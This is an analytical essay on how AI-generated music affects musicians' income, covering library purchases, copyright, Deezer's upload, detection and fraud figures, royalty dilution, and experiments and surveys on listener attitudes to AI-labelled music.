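The music library Epidemic spent SEK 111 million on buying music in 2025, down slightly from SEK 115 million. The stronger krona could account for some of the fall if the company paid musicians in other currencies.

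A library may gain little by generating its own tracks. In the same figures, Epidemic's music purchases came to about 6% of its 2025 revenue, while personnel cost nine times as much. Buying no music would have saved Epidemic that 6%, and perhaps some royalties. Generating tracks would also put at risk a library's main advantage over Suno. Epidemic, for example, promises its customers human-made music with clear rights.

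### Copyright, warranties and insurance

Clear rights matter because a buyer can be sued over music that someone else made. When a company licenses a track for a film, the library normally gives a warranty, a contractual promise that it owns the rights, and may also agree to pay the costs if somebody sues. Distributors commonly require the film's producer to have insurance against copyright claims, and insurers want to know that the producer has cleared the music.

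A generated track makes these promises harder to give. In Hypebot's *Why AI Tracks Put Music Supervisors in an Impossible Position* (2026), Chris Castle argues that a music supervisor can't trace where a generated track came from. With an ordinary sample, the supervisor can find the owners of the song and the recording and ask permission. A generator may have trained on millions of recordings, and its output doesn't come with a list of the ones that influenced it. Castle also says people pitch AI tracks to supervisors under aliases or through libraries that reveal little about the tracks' origin, so a supervisor who wants to avoid AI may license it by mistake.

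Castle is a fierce critic of the AI companies and gives no figures on how many supervisors reject AI tracks. His argument about training data is weaker for models trained on licensed music, as Suno's v6 is, at least in part.

A licensed model doesn't settle who owns the output. PCAM's *They Didn’t Own the Music Used to Create the Platform* points out that Suno gives paying subscribers a commercial licence, but that the music still largely can't be copyrighted. The US Copyright Office concluded in January 2025 that typing prompts doesn't, by itself, make someone the author of the result. A restaurant chain that builds a campaign around a generated jingle may have no way to stop a competitor from using the same tune.

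This could explain why some advertisers ask a composer to copy a track they could have used directly. A new recording has human performers and a clear owner. But if the composer copies the melody note for note, it may be no easier to protect than before. Partos worries that such work makes AI soundtracks look legitimate.

Copyright can be a reason for people who post videos online to use AI music. In the Berklee survey, 86.6% of respondents faced some barrier to using popular or recognizable music. About a third found licensing too confusing, and 32.3% mentioned copyright strikes or automated claims against their videos. A generated track may seem safer to online video creators than a famous song, and they don't need a distributor's approval or an exclusive jingle. The need for approval or exclusivity therefore protects musicians most in expensive films and big campaigns, and hardly at all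 in small productions.

### Background playlists before generators

Long before AI, companies bought human performances as interchangeable background sound. From the 1930s, Muzak hired musicians to record music for restaurants and workplaces. Streaming created a much larger market for such music, because millions of people put on a playlist to study or fall asleep and never look at the artists' names.

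In 2016 Tim Ingham reported in Music Business Worldwide that Spotify was paying producers flat fees for tracks that appeared on its mood playlists under invented artist names. Spotify replied in 2017 that it had never created fake artists. It said it owned no rights to the music, and that it licensed and paid royalties on every track.

The journalist Liz Pelly described a Spotify programme called Perfect Fit Content in *The Ghosts in the Machine*, a Harper's Magazine article based on her book *Mood Machine* (2025). She drew on internal messages and accounts from former employees. Outside companies, including Epidemic Sound, supplied tracks to suit particular playlists, on terms that gave Spotify a better profit margin. According to Pelly, by 2023 more than 150 playlists, including "Deep Focus" and "Cocktail Jazz", consisted almost entirely of this music. Spotify denied that it had encouraged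 its staff to add these tracks.

Pelly's account and Spotify's 2017 statement are mostly compatible, because Spotify could license every track from an outside company, own none of them and still prefer the cheaper ones. The invented names don't prove that Spotify created the artists, since suppliers could have chosen the names.

One jazz musician told Pelly that he wrote simple tunes to match a target playlist, then recorded about 15 of them in an hour or two, usually in one take. If three players and an engineer each got $300 for such a session, the label would pay $1,200, or $80 a track. Artists who had hoped to get their own music onto "Cocktail Jazz" lost listeners to these recordings, while the players gained session work.

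A few people did very well. In 2024 the Swedish newspaper Dagens Nyheter identified the composer Johan Röhr as the person behind more than 650 artist names, with some 15 billion streams on Spotify. His label, Overtone Studios, belongs to the Epidemic group, whose tracks get more than 20 billion streams a year. Röhr became a kind of superstar, though his listeners didn't know his name. Rosen's theory doesn't quite cover this, because listeners weren't choosing Röhr for his talent. He had a place on the playlists and could supply them with a lot of music.

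Generators compete directly with people who work this way. The consultancy Bain expects them to offer streaming services a cheap, royalty-free source of sleep and study music. At 50 cents a download, a label could replace 1,000 of the $80 jazz recordings for $500. The players and engineers would lose $80,000 in fees, and listeners who never knew who was playing might not notice the change.

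## Uploads, streams and royalties on streaming services

A label that fills a sleep playlist with generated tracks takes royalties from other musicians only if the tracks get played. Streaming services log every play, so they can best measure how much listening has moved to generated music. The most detailed public figures come from Deezer, a French service that has used its own AI detector on new music since January 2025.

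### Half the uploads, a few per cent of the streams

| Month | Fully AI-generated tracks per day | Share of new uploads | Share of all streams |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 10,000 | About 10% | |
| April 2025 | 20,000 | 18% | |
| November 2025 | 50,000 | 34% | About 0.5% |
| January 2026 | 60,000 | 39% | 1–3% |
| April 2026 | Nearly 75,000 | 44% | 1–3% |
| June 2026 | 90,000 | Over 50% on peak days | 1–3% |

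The 2025 figures come from Music In Africa's *AI-generated music now makes up a third of daily uploads to Deezer* and The Next Web's *Over half the music uploaded to Deezer is now AI* (2026). The 2026 figures come from Music In Africa's *Deezer ramps up fight against AI music fraud* and *AI-generated music surges on Deezer as synthetic uploads spike sharply*, the law firm Venable (2026) and Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026). Deezer did all the counting, and it has a commercial interest in the subject because it began licensing its detector to other companies in January 2026.

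The Next Web reported that AI tracks made up more than half of Deezer's uploads for the whole of June. In its own notes, Deezer reported that figure only for peak days, and it was still doing so in October.

Uploads of other music don't seem to have fallen. In January 2025, Deezer received about 10,000 generated tracks a day, or 10% of uploads, which implies about 90,000 other tracks a day. The same calculation gives about 97,000 in November 2025 and 95,000 in April 2026. Generated tracks have therefore added to the usual number of new recordings. Some of those other recordings may contain generated parts, because Deezer's figures cover only fully AI-generated tracks. A drummer can lose a session to generated drums on a song with a human singer, but the table doesn't include such songs.

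Deezer's running totals are hard to reconcile with the 90,000 AI tracks a day it says it receives. The company tagged 13.4 million AI tracks in 2025 and had detected more than 42 million by August 2026, according to *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026). The difference is about 28.6 million tracks over eight months, or 118,000 a day. The larger total may include older tracks that Deezer found later.

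The gap between AI's share of uploads and its share of streams is weak evidence that listeners reject nearly all AI music. The uploads are one day's new tracks, while the streams cover the whole catalogue, including decades of famous songs. New songs by unknown human artists also get few plays. A fairer comparison would compare AI-generated tracks with human ones uploaded in the same week by artists without a following.

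Deezer leaves the AI tracks it detects out of editorial playlists and algorithmic recommendations, and says this is why they get so few plays. Even so, their share of streams rose from about 0.5% in November 2025 to between 1% and 3% two months later. Deezer has given the same wide range ever since, so it is unclear from the public figures whether listening has kept growing along with uploads.

### How the detector works, and when it fails

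Most music generators first produce a compressed version of a track, then expand it into full audio through several layers of a neural network. Dugelay, Barand and colleagues (2026) explain in *Improved Robustness in AI-Generated Music Detection* that each layer leaves faint, evenly spaced peaks in the sound's spectrum. For example, a layer that turns 1,000 samples per second into 8,000 leaves peaks at 0, 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 Hz. Several layers together leave a more complicated pattern. This pattern depends on the network's design, regardless of the music it was trained on, so it works like a fingerprint of that design.

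A detector can find the fingerprint by averaging the spectrum over time, subtracting its smooth part and checking whether the remaining peaks match those of a known generator. Deezer's tool looks for similar traces, which people usually can't hear, and can often identify which generator made the track.

Deezer says its detector misses about two in every 1,000 AI tracks and wrongly flags fewer than one in 10,000 human ones. Roughly 90,000 of each arrive a day, so the detector would miss about 180 AI tracks and wrongly flag at most nine human ones. Over a year, it could wrongly flag up to about 3,300 human tracks, and the musicians who made them would lose their place in Deezer's recommendations.

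The real error rates could be higher when someone is trying to fool the detector. Afchar, Meseguer-Brocal and Hennequin (2025), all then at Deezer, reached 99.8% accuracy in a test but warned in *AI-Generated Music Detection and its Challenges* that altered audio and unfamiliar generators could cause problems. Dugelay and colleagues cite an earlier detector whose accuracy fell to between 1% and 3% when researchers shifted the pitch of the tracks.

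Speeding up a track causes a similar problem. At 10% faster, a peak at 8,000 Hz moves to 8,800 Hz, where the detector doesn't check for it. Dugelay and colleagues, two of whom work at Deezer, solved this by using a logarithmic frequency scale, on which a change of speed moves every peak by the same distance. Their detector can therefore slide the known pattern along until it fits. It remained nearly perfect on tracks played at 0.7 to 1.4 times normal speed. The experiments covered Suno's v5 and older generators, but not v6, which came out later.

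If Deezer's detector misses AI tracks, Deezer counts them as human-made, and its figures for AI uploads and streams are too low. The error may be larger for streams, because people who hope to earn royalties have the most reason to disguise their tracks.

### Fraud and impersonation

Many AI tracks on streaming services are played only by bots, which the uploaders use to collect royalties. Suppose a fraudster runs 1,000 accounts that each play 600 songs a day. At half a cent per play, they bring in $3,000 a day. The service would notice if all 600,000 plays went to one song by an unknown artist, so the fraudster spreads them over 100,000 tracks, with six plays each. AI generators can produce that many tracks cheaply. Venable describes a defendant who pleaded guilty in the United States in 2026 over a scheme with hundreds of thousands of AI songs.

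Deezer judged that up to 85% of the streams of fully AI-generated tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, compared with 8% of streams across its whole catalogue. An earlier estimate, from November 2025, was up to 70%. Deezer doesn't pay royalties on streams it considers fraudulent.

However, most streaming fraud apparently doesn't involve AI-generated music. If AI tracks had 3% of streams and 85% of those were fraudulent, their fraudulent streams made up about 2.6% of all streams, or just under a third of the 8% that Deezer classed as fraud. If AI tracks had only 1% of streams, they accounted for about a tenth of the fraud.

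Other fraudsters attract real listeners by using the name or voice of an artist who already has fans. Sony Music has reported takedowns of more than 135,000 recordings that impersonated its artists. *Tidal Music takes a stand against AI music* (Giella, 2026) reports that Tidal, a smaller streaming service, has removed over 65,000 tracks it suspected of impersonating artists by name. These numbers indicate how often people try this, but not how much money artists lost. A fake that the label found before anyone played it cost the artist no royalties, but one that stayed on a star's profile for a month could have taken thousands of dollars.

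### How generated tracks dilute royalties

Most streaming services pay for recordings out of a pro rata royalty pool, a fixed share of the service's revenue that it divides among rights holders by their share of streams:

payment = pool × (rights holder's streams ÷ all streams that qualify for payment)

When other tracks draw streams, each rights holder's share falls, which people in the industry call dilution. In a $1 million pool where AI tracks draw 3% of the streams and the service pays for all of them, everyone else loses 3%, or $30,000. If the service excludes 85% of the AI streams as fraudulent, the loss is

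(0.03 × 0.15) ÷ (0.97 + 0.03 × 0.15) ≈ 0.46%

or about $4,600. With AI tracks at 1% of streams, it would be only 0.15%. Since "up to 85%" is an upper limit, the loss could also be larger. It would be 0.92% if AI tracks had 3% of streams and 70% of those were fraudulent.

All these estimates are far below PMP Strategy's forecast for 2028, which would require generated tracks to earn about 18% of streaming revenue. Deezer took part in the study behind that forecast and still cites its headline figure. It also says its own measures have kept the impact of AI music on human artists' royalties minimal on its service.

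Subscribers don't pay more for extra plays, so streams of generated tracks lower the payment per stream even if people listen to as much human music as before. If someone starts playing generated rain sounds all night and changes nothing else, every artist on the service earns slightly less per stream. To make up for this, generated music would have to bring in new subscribers or lead existing ones to pay more.

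Whether generated tracks add to other listening or replace it matters a great deal to individual artists. Suppose a $1 million pool covers 100 million streams. A pianist who records sleep music has 100,000 of them, and a pop singer has a million. Generated tracks then get three million streams. If they replace other music, the pianist loses half her plays and the singer loses none. The table shows what their recordings earn before any label takes its share:

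| | Per stream | Pianist | Pop singer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No generated tracks | 1.00¢ | $1,000 | $10,000 |
| Generated tracks add three million streams | 0.97¢ | $971 | $9,709 |
| They replace three million streams | 1.00¢ | $500 | $10,000 |
| They replace them, but earn no royalties | 1.03¢ | $515 | $10,309 |

An average loss of 3% can therefore include a 50% loss for a musician whose music is easy to replace. If a streaming service refuses to pay for generated tracks, this hardly helps her, because most of the money saved goes to artists who kept their listeners. The policy does remove the reason for uploaders of generated tracks to compete with her, at least if other services do the same.

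Session musicians paid a flat fee lose nothing directly, but they could lose work later if artists like the pianist can no longer afford to hire them.

### Is Deezer typical?

Other services probably receive a similar share of AI tracks, because distributors usually send the same release to all of them. Tidal's figures fit this. Giella reports that Tidal found 43% of the tracks it received over 90 days in the autumn of 2026 were wholly AI-generated, as were more than 60% of those it received on November 6.

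Generated tracks could, however, make up a much larger share of streams on a service that recommends them than they do on Deezer. A service that is worse at catching bots could also pay royalties on a much larger share of those streams. Both would increase the dilution of musicians' royalties.

Spotify, which is far larger than Deezer, has published counts of spam but doesn't give AI's share of uploads or streams in its policy announcements. In September 2025 Spotify said it had removed over 75 million "spammy" tracks in 12 months. In October 2026 it said it had taken more than 50 million "slop and spam" tracks out of its recommendations so far that year, according to *Spotify Excludes 50M AI Slop Tracks from Recommendations* (Houghton, 2026). Neither figure measures AI music specifically, because spam also includes duplicates and very short tracks that exist only to collect royalties, and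 people uploaded both before AI generators existed.

Spotify said its music payouts totaled $10 billion in 2024. If generated tracks earned 3% of a pool that size, other rights holders would lose $300 million a year. If fraudulent streams were excluded at Deezer's rate, they would lose about $46 million. Both figures are hypothetical, not estimates of what has happened on Spotify, but they show how much catching bots could reduce the losses.

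*Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that of more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services in October 2026, nearly 57% already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. This shows that generated tracks reach ordinary listeners on other services, but those listeners may hardly ever play them. Even a very small share of AI music could produce this result. If each person had saved 500 tracks, and one saved track in 600 was AI-generated, about 57% would have at least one by chance.

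### What the services do about it

| Service | Main measures |
|---|---|
| Deezer | Tags AI albums, doesn't recommend AI tracks, doesn't pay for fraudulent streams |
| Spotify | Labels AI artist identities and doesn't normally recommend them, filters spam, displays voluntary AI credits |
| Apple Music and Amazon Music | Require distributors to label tracks and to prove consent for training data |
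| Tidal | Stopped paying royalties on fully AI-generated tracks, and bans them from December 9, 2026 |
| Bandcamp | Bans AI-generated music |

The entries for Apple and Amazon come from Houghton, and the one for Bandcamp from Paste's *Over half of new Deezer uploads are AI-generated*.

Tidal's experience suggests that a small service can't do much to discourage uploads by refusing to pay for AI tracks. Tidal had stopped paying for them by July, yet they made up 43% of deliveries in the 90 days before late November, when it announced a ban on fully AI-generated music. An uploader who sends a track to every service at once saves nothing by leaving out Tidal. Tidal will now forbid distributors to deliver fully AI-generated tracks and will delete those already on the service. *TIDAL Bans 100% AI Music, Deleting 29 Million Tracks* (Houghton, 2026) puts the number to be deleted at 29 million, while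 *TIDAL Fully Bans AI-Generated Music* (Resnikoff, 2026) puts it at roughly 27 million. Tracks that people made with some AI help can stay.

Spotify still pays standard royalties on legitimate streams of AI music. Its AI Persona badge, which listeners began to see in September 2026, describes the artist's public identity, not how the music was made. Spotify applies it to profiles with a photorealistic AI-generated identity, starting with those that have reached a certain audience size. Spotify doesn't recommend these artists unless, for example, the listener already follows them. A musician who plays every note but uses an AI-generated face might get the badge, while someone who uploads generated sleep music under an invented name with a picture of a lake might never get it. Artists can appeal, as Michigan Public's *Spotify will now label AI creators posing as human artists* (2026) explains.

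Spotify relies on AI credits for information about the music itself. Artists supply these credits through their label or distributor, and Spotify receives tens of thousands of them a day. A missing credit doesn't mean that a track was made without AI, since a fraudster has no reason to submit one.

Since 2024 Spotify has also paid recording royalties only on tracks with at least 1,000 streams in the previous 12 months. This makes it less profitable to upload huge numbers of tracks that get a few plays each. But the fraudster with 600,000 daily plays and 100,000 tracks would get about 2,200 plays per track a year, enough to be paid. Human musicians with very small audiences also lose royalties under the rule, though at half a cent per stream they lose less than $5 a year per track.

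Since July 2026 Deezer has been deleting AI tracks that fraudsters use and AI tracks that nobody has played for six months. Deleting unplayed tracks makes search results less crowded, but it can't reduce dilution because those tracks weren't earning anything. By the end of 2026 Deezer also plans to let listeners remove AI music from their search results.

### Has AI increased the supply of recordings?

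Deezer's detector counts AI-generated tracks directly. In *Can AI Transform Music Production?*, a master's thesis at Erasmus University Rotterdam, Kaczmarczyk (2025) instead looked for a change in the total number of releases. The data covered about 3.2 million releases from 2000 to 2024 and came from MusicBrainz, a volunteer-edited music encyclopedia.

Releases grew by about 4,600 a year from 2000 to 2015, almost in a straight line. Kaczmarczyk extended the line to 2024 and tested whether the actual numbers departed from it after 2016, when the first AI composition tools came out. The test uses a measure called the C statistic:

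C = 1 − (sum of squared changes from year to year) ÷ (2 × sum of squared distances from the average)

C is near zero when the yearly departures from the line vary randomly, and higher when departures in neighbouring years are similar, as happens when a series drifts away from its old trend. For the full period, C was 0.71, which is statistically significant. The thesis concludes that the arrival of AI coincided with faster growth in the supply of recordings.

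The yearly numbers don't support a link to AI:

| Year | Releases | Compared with the 2000–2015 trend |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 144,909 | +4,015 |
| 2018 | 160,203 | +10,032 |
| 2020 | 194,999 | +35,552 |
| 2022 | 175,454 | +6,730 |
| 2023 | 168,807 | −4,555 |
| 2024 | 146,218 | −31,782 |

Releases peaked in the first year of the pandemic, long before AI tools could generate a convincing song from a text prompt, and were below the trend by the time Suno and Udio became popular. The C statistic doesn't distinguish a rise from a fall, so the drop in 2023 and 2024 contributes to the significant result, as does the earlier growth. Part of the drop is also due to late data entry, since volunteers often take more than a year to enter new releases. The thesis also reports an average departure from the trend of 64,848 releases a year after 2015, but that is the total for all nine years, and the average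 is about 7,200.

Kaczmarczyk acknowledges that the method can't separate AI from other causes. The database is also a poor source of data on generated music, because few people will add AI tracks to an encyclopedia. It lists 146,218 albums, singles and other releases for all of 2024, while Deezer now receives 90,000 AI tracks every day.

### Being found among more tracks

Dilution has probably cost most artists well under 1% of their streaming income on Deezer. Being discovered is a bigger problem for new artists, because a song can't earn anything until someone comes across it. Recommendations are one of the main ways listeners find songs, and services can make only a limited number of them.

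Suppose a service makes ten million recommendations of new music a day, divided equally among new tracks. With 100,000 uploads, each track gets 100 recommendations. With 180,000 uploads, half of them AI-generated, each gets about 56. If the service leaves out the AI-generated half, each remaining track gets about 111. Real services don't divide recommendations equally. A famous singer's new single will reach her fans however many tracks come out that day, so the extra uploads most hurt artists the service has no data on yet.

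This loss wouldn't appear in any of Deezer's figures. An artist who never finds an audience has no earlier royalties to compare with. Generated tracks can also take up recommendations even if listeners skip them after a few seconds and they earn almost nothing. Excluding generated tracks from recommendations may therefore help new artists more than withholding royalties on those tracks does.

But new artists already had trouble getting noticed before music generators arrived, when Deezer was receiving about 90,000 tracks a day from other sources. Spotify could measure how much harder AI has made it by comparing genres that had many AI personas when its AI Persona rule took effect with genres that had few. If generated music had been crowding out newcomers, new human artists in the genres with many AI personas should have gained listeners after September 2026 relative to those in the other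 genres.

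## Experiments on what listeners value

*Apple Music's Big AI Test* (Barmack, 2026) reports that AI-generated tracks make up a third of new uploads to Apple Music but less than 0.5% of listening. As with Deezer's figures, this doesn't show that listeners dislike them. In an experiment, researchers can play people the same song and tell only some of them that AI made it. If the people who were told would pay less for the song, human-made music has a price premium that doesn't depend on how it sounds.

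### Can people hear the difference?

In 2025 the research company Ipsos tested 9,000 people in eight countries for Deezer. It played them two AI-generated songs and one human-made song, and 97% failed to identify all three correctly. O'Brien's *97 percent of people struggle to identify AI music* calls this alarming but not the whole story. Someone guessing at random on each song would get all three right 12.5% of the time, so a pass rate of 3% is worse than guessing. Either many people answered that they didn't know, or these songs misled most listeners in the same way. The test used only three songs, so the result may not hold for others.

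A test with more varied songs gave a less extreme result. In *Echoes of Humanity* (2025), listeners heard a Suno song and a song by an independent human artist, then said which was which. They did no better than guessing when the researchers paired songs at random, but they could tell the difference when the songs were very similar. Listeners used clues such as repetitive structure and synthetic-sounding vocals, which are probably easier to notice when the songs have the same style. A film editor choosing between two similar piano tracks can make that comparison, but someone listening to a playlist normally can't.

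The 152 participants in *Understanding Listener Perceptions of AI and Human-Composed Music in Emotional Applications* (2025) tended to prefer AI music but to find human music more effective at producing the intended emotion, such as calm.

The essay *Dream machine* (2026) asks why people would pay for a difference they can't hear. One possible reason is that they care who made the music. Collectors pay far more for an original painting than for a copy they can't distinguish from it.

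### What people will pay once they know

In *When Music is Made by AI*, Friedrichsen, Schwarz and Clement (2026) tested this with German-speaking participants. They summarized the work in May 2026 in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center.

| Study | Participants | Method | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (2018 and 2021) | 2,000 | Survey of attitudes | Most people weren't averse to AI music |
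| 2 (2024) | 425 | Electronic dance music, with or without an AI label | The label didn't lower ratings |
| 3 (2024) | 1,248 | AI and human songs, with or without disclosure | Disclosure lowered ratings and willingness to pay |

The third study, by Friedrichsen and colleagues, is the most informative. Its participants regularly listened to pop or electronic dance music. The researchers varied who had made the song and whether participants were told, then asked how likely they were to listen again and how much they would pay to hear the song.

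Listeners who didn't know a song's origin said they were more likely to replay the AI songs than the human-made ones, but they were willing to pay about the same for both. When they learned that AI had made a song, they became less likely to want to hear it again and were willing to pay less for it, which gave human-made music a premium.

ProMarket reports that willingness to pay fell, but not by how much. A label that could make an AI song for 50 cents would hardly care if listeners would pay 2% less for it, but might keep hiring people if they would pay 50% less. ProMarket also doesn't say which generator made the songs in the experiment, though it mentions Suno and Google's MusicLM as examples of generators.

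The drop came mainly from pop listeners, which may explain why the second study, which used only dance music, found no drop. Pop fans often follow a singer's life as well as the songs, while dance producers have long made much of their music with machines. Session singers may therefore have more protection in pop than in dance music, if listeners know whether a singer is real.

### The same music with a different label

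In *Is there a “mind” behind the music?*, Wu and Holmes (2026) measured whether people imagine a story while listening to instrumental music. In their first study, 99 American adults heard six one-minute clips by composers such as Mozart and Debussy, all played on synthesized instruments, and guessed whether a person or a computer had composed each one. The more confident they were that the composer was human, the more likely they were to imagine a story, and the more engaging they found it.

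This result could mean that people imagine less when they think a computer wrote the music, or that they conclude a piece has a human composer because it made them imagine a vivid story. Wu and Holmes therefore ran a second study, with 300 people, in which the researchers chose the label.

Wu and Holmes used four human compositions and four similar pieces generated by AIVA, an AI composition program. While each clip played, the screen showed either "Composer: Human" or "Composer: AI". Each participant heard human and AI pieces under both true and false labels, so the researchers could separate the effect of the label from that of the music.

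| Measure | Labelled human | Labelled AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clips that led listeners to imagine a story | 57% | 50% |
| Engagement with the story, from 1 to 6 | 3.42 | 3.23 |

The true composer made no significant difference to either measure. The AI label reduced engagement even when a person had written the piece. The label's effect seemed somewhat larger for pieces AIVA had composed, but this could have been due to chance.

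These effects are small. The fall in engagement is about a sixth of a standard deviation, so scores under the two labels overlapped almost completely. Wu and Holmes write that attributing music to AI can lead to a listening experience "devoid of the mental narratives" that music evokes. That exaggerates their result, since people still imagined a story for half of the clips with an AI label.

The label also made people less likely to feel that the music was meant to express something, which may be why they imagined fewer stories. In two earlier experiments, Wu and Holmes described the AI composer in more detail instead of using a short label. The results were in the same direction but mostly not statistically significant, and both experiments were too small to be conclusive.

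The experiment can't show whether people would abandon AI music, because every clip played for at least 60 seconds and listeners couldn't skip it. They also weren't asked to pay. A listener who no longer imagines a story may still leave the music on while cooking.

### When the label makes little difference

Other experiments suggest that an AI label affects people most before they hear the music. In *Liking Without Endorsing*, Edelblum and Poe found that people expected to enjoy AI music less, but that the gap narrowed once they had listened. According to the University of Dayton's *Listeners say they hate AI music — until they press play* (2026), 88% of people preferred human-made music in the abstract, but within 60 seconds of listening, they rated a song labelled as AI as highly as the same song labelled as human.

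But they remained 15–25% less willing to endorse the AI song, for example by replaying it, sharing it or exploring the artist. These actions turn chance listeners into fans. A musician with a small following may therefore benefit more from being known to be human than the ratings suggest. Labels shown before people press play could also have more effect than labels they find later in the credits.

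PsyPost's *An AI label fails to trigger negative bias* reports an experiment in which an AI label didn't lower the ratings that 64 students in Singapore gave to Suno pop songs. The researchers started with 90 students and sensibly excluded those who hadn't paid attention or had guessed the study's purpose, since people who know the purpose may try to give the "right" answer. But 64 people are too few to rule out an effect as small as the one Wu and Holmes found, and the students, whose average age was 20, may be more used to AI than older listeners.

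Stammer, Strauss and Knees (2025), in *Perception of AI-Generated Music*, call the evidence for a bias against AI-labelled music "far from uniform". In their study, which covered many genres and two AI models, people's attitude to AI was the best predictor of how much they liked the music. If that finding holds, the premium listeners place on human-made music could grow or shrink as opinions about AI change, even if the music stays the same.

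Session musicians mostly perform music that other people wrote, so an experiment about performers is more relevant to them than one about composers. *AI performer bias* (Ansani et al., 2024) found that people liked piano music less when they thought an AI had performed it instead of a pianist. Musical experts showed the same bias as everyone else. When asked how the two versions differed, participants described differences in rhythm, tempo and dynamics that weren't there. People evidently can't always explain why they prefer a human performance, so a producer who makes programmed parts sound looser to keep listeners may not be addressing the reason for their preference.

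### Do people pay what they say they will?

People have little reason to be careful when they name a price they won't have to pay, but economists can make their answers binding. Each participant names the most they would pay for a song, the experimenter draws a price at random, and anyone who named at least that much must buy the song at the price drawn. A participant who misstates their limit therefore risks overpaying or missing a song they wanted. ProMarket doesn't report whether the listeners in the German experiment faced any such consequence.

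In an experiment, Abel and Johnson gave more than 650 Americans the first half of a short story written by AI. Half of the participants knew this, while the others believed that a human author, Jason Brown, had written it. The researchers asked participants to rate the story and measured how much they would pay to read the ending.

People rated the story lower when they knew AI had written it, but they spent as long reading and were willing to pay as much for the ending. Afterwards, almost 40% said they would have paid less for the same story if AI had written it instead of a person. Abel and Johnson conclude that people's stated biases may not reliably predict what they will pay.

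Surveys might exaggerate the premium for human-made music in the same way. But the comparison isn't exact, because someone halfway through a story may pay to find out how it ends, whoever wrote it, and a song doesn't create that kind of suspense. Fans also replay a favourite song hundreds of times, so a small reluctance to replay an AI track could reduce its total listening far more than a single experiment would show.

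A streaming service could measure how AI labels affect listening without asking people to predict their own behaviour. It could show the labels to a random half of its users, recommend the same songs to both groups, and record how often each group skipped, replayed or saved them. If the labels reduced replays by 20%, for example, the service could calculate the effect on royalties.

For streaming, this would be more useful than asking people to price a song, because subscribers don't pay per song. Artists benefit only if people play human music more or subscribe because of it. At Deezer's current levels of AI listening, labeling AI tracks would have little effect on artists' pay. If AI tracks had 3% of the streams that earn royalties, and labeling cut those streams by a fifth, other artists' royalties would rise by only about 0.6%. The effect would be larger if AI tracks had a larger share.

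### What listeners want, according to surveys

Listeners resist AI music much more strongly in surveys than in experiments. In the 2025 Deezer survey, 40% of respondents said they would skip AI songs entirely, according to BusinessWorld. EMARKETER's *Consumers are struggling to recognize AI in music* reports that about 52% were uncomfortable that they couldn't tell AI music from human-made music. But people can skip AI songs on principle only if they know which songs are AI-generated.

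Deezer and Ipsos surveyed another 9,000 people in the same number of countries for the November 2026 edition. Wendel reports that 80% wanted labels on both fully AI-generated and AI-assisted music, and 72% of streaming users wanted to know when a service recommended a fully AI-generated track. Fewer, 41%, wanted to filter such tracks out, which suggests that more people want the information than want to avoid the music. Demand for labels helps Deezer license its detector.

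In the same survey, 74% of streaming users thought their playlists contained no fully AI-generated music. Deezer contrasts this with its finding that nearly 57% of new subscribers from other services already had at least one such track. If 57% of the surveyed users also had one, at least 31% would have AI music while thinking they had none (57% minus the 26% who didn't think so). The real figure could be quite different, since people who switch to Deezer may not resemble streaming users in the eight countries surveyed.

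Opinion of AI music seems to have become more negative during 2025. The entertainment data company Luminate found that net interest, the share of people who feel positive minus the share who feel negative, fell from −13% in May to −20% in November, according to Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms*. About a third of people were indifferent. If everyone else felt either positive or negative, a net figure of −20% implies that roughly 43% felt negative and 23% positive.

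The fall was particularly clear among younger listeners, and it came from people who had switched from positive to negative. Luminate didn't ask them why. Audrey Schomer, who wrote its report, suggests that musicians' campaigns against AI and worries about jobs may have contributed. People were especially negative about new AI songs that imitate an existing artist. The figures also cover partial uses of AI, such as writing lyrics, so they don't measure demand for fully AI-generated tracks alone.

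The newer Deezer survey suggests that the decline continued in the United States, where 37% now consider AI a valuable tool for making music, down 17 percentage points in a year. In the Netherlands, preference for both human-made music and vinyl records has risen, according to NL Times' *Majority in Netherlands want labels for AI-generated music* (2026).

In a survey by the polling company YouGov, 22% of Norwegians said they would pay extra for a streaming service without AI music, and more than half said they would prefer a service with only human-made music, as Digi.no's *Mange vil betale for strømmetjeneste uten KI-musikk* reports. YouGov did the survey for Nordic collecting societies, whose members would benefit from such a service. If 22% of subscribers actually paid 10% more, total subscription revenue would rise by 2.2%. Tidal's ban on fully AI-generated music will let people act on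 this preference, although they may join for other reasons.

### Why the premium depends on credible labels

Even a large human premium is worth little to musicians if buyers can't tell which music people made. Suppose listeners buy songs individually and would pay $1 for one they knew was human-made, but 70 cents for one they knew was AI-generated. Half of the songs are AI-generated, and the songs sound equally good. Buyers who see no label will then pay an average of the two prices, weighted by how likely the song is to be human-made:

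| Share of AI songs that carry an AI label | Price of an unlabelled song |
|---|---|
| None | 85¢ |
| 10% | 86¢ |
| 50% | 90¢ |
| 99% | Just under $1 |

Without labels, human musicians lose 15 cents a song, and people who upload AI songs gain 15 cents. The music is commodified even though buyers care who made it, because they have to treat all unlabelled songs as interchangeable. Under an honour system, an uploader who admits to using AI gets 70 cents instead of about 86, so dishonest uploaders have good reason not to disclose it.

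Music Business Worldwide's *Listeners engage less deeply with music labeled as AI* explains that Apple Music's Transparency Tags, like Spotify's AI Credits, rely on uploaders to disclose their use of AI. Deezer's detector doesn't depend on disclosure, though some uploaders may find ways to fool it.

Services could also label human artists. In April 2026 Spotify introduced a "Verified by Spotify" badge, which isn't available to profiles that appear mainly to represent AI artists. Human artists have a reason to seek the badge, which avoids some of the problem with self-disclosure. But AI-generated music can also appear on a human artist's profile. The folk musician Murphy Campbell found AI-cloned covers of her songs on her own Spotify profile, where fans had good reason to think they were hers.

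Many listeners may not check whether music is AI-generated. The Velvet Sundown passed a million monthly listeners on Spotify in 2025 before its operators confirmed that its music was. Other listeners know and don't mind. Xania Monet, an openly AI-generated singer, reached the Billboard charts with lyrics by the Mississippi poet Telisha "Nikki" Jones. Jones gives fans a real person and story to care about, but the recordings have no human singer or band.

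### Who gets the premium?

Monet's success suggests that session musicians and engineers could gain little from a premium for human artists. In the 2026 Deezer survey, 54% of respondents considered it unacceptable for a favourite artist to create a full track with little human involvement, but 45% accepted the artist using AI to produce, mix or master tracks. A singer could therefore stop paying a mixing engineer and keep many fans' goodwill.

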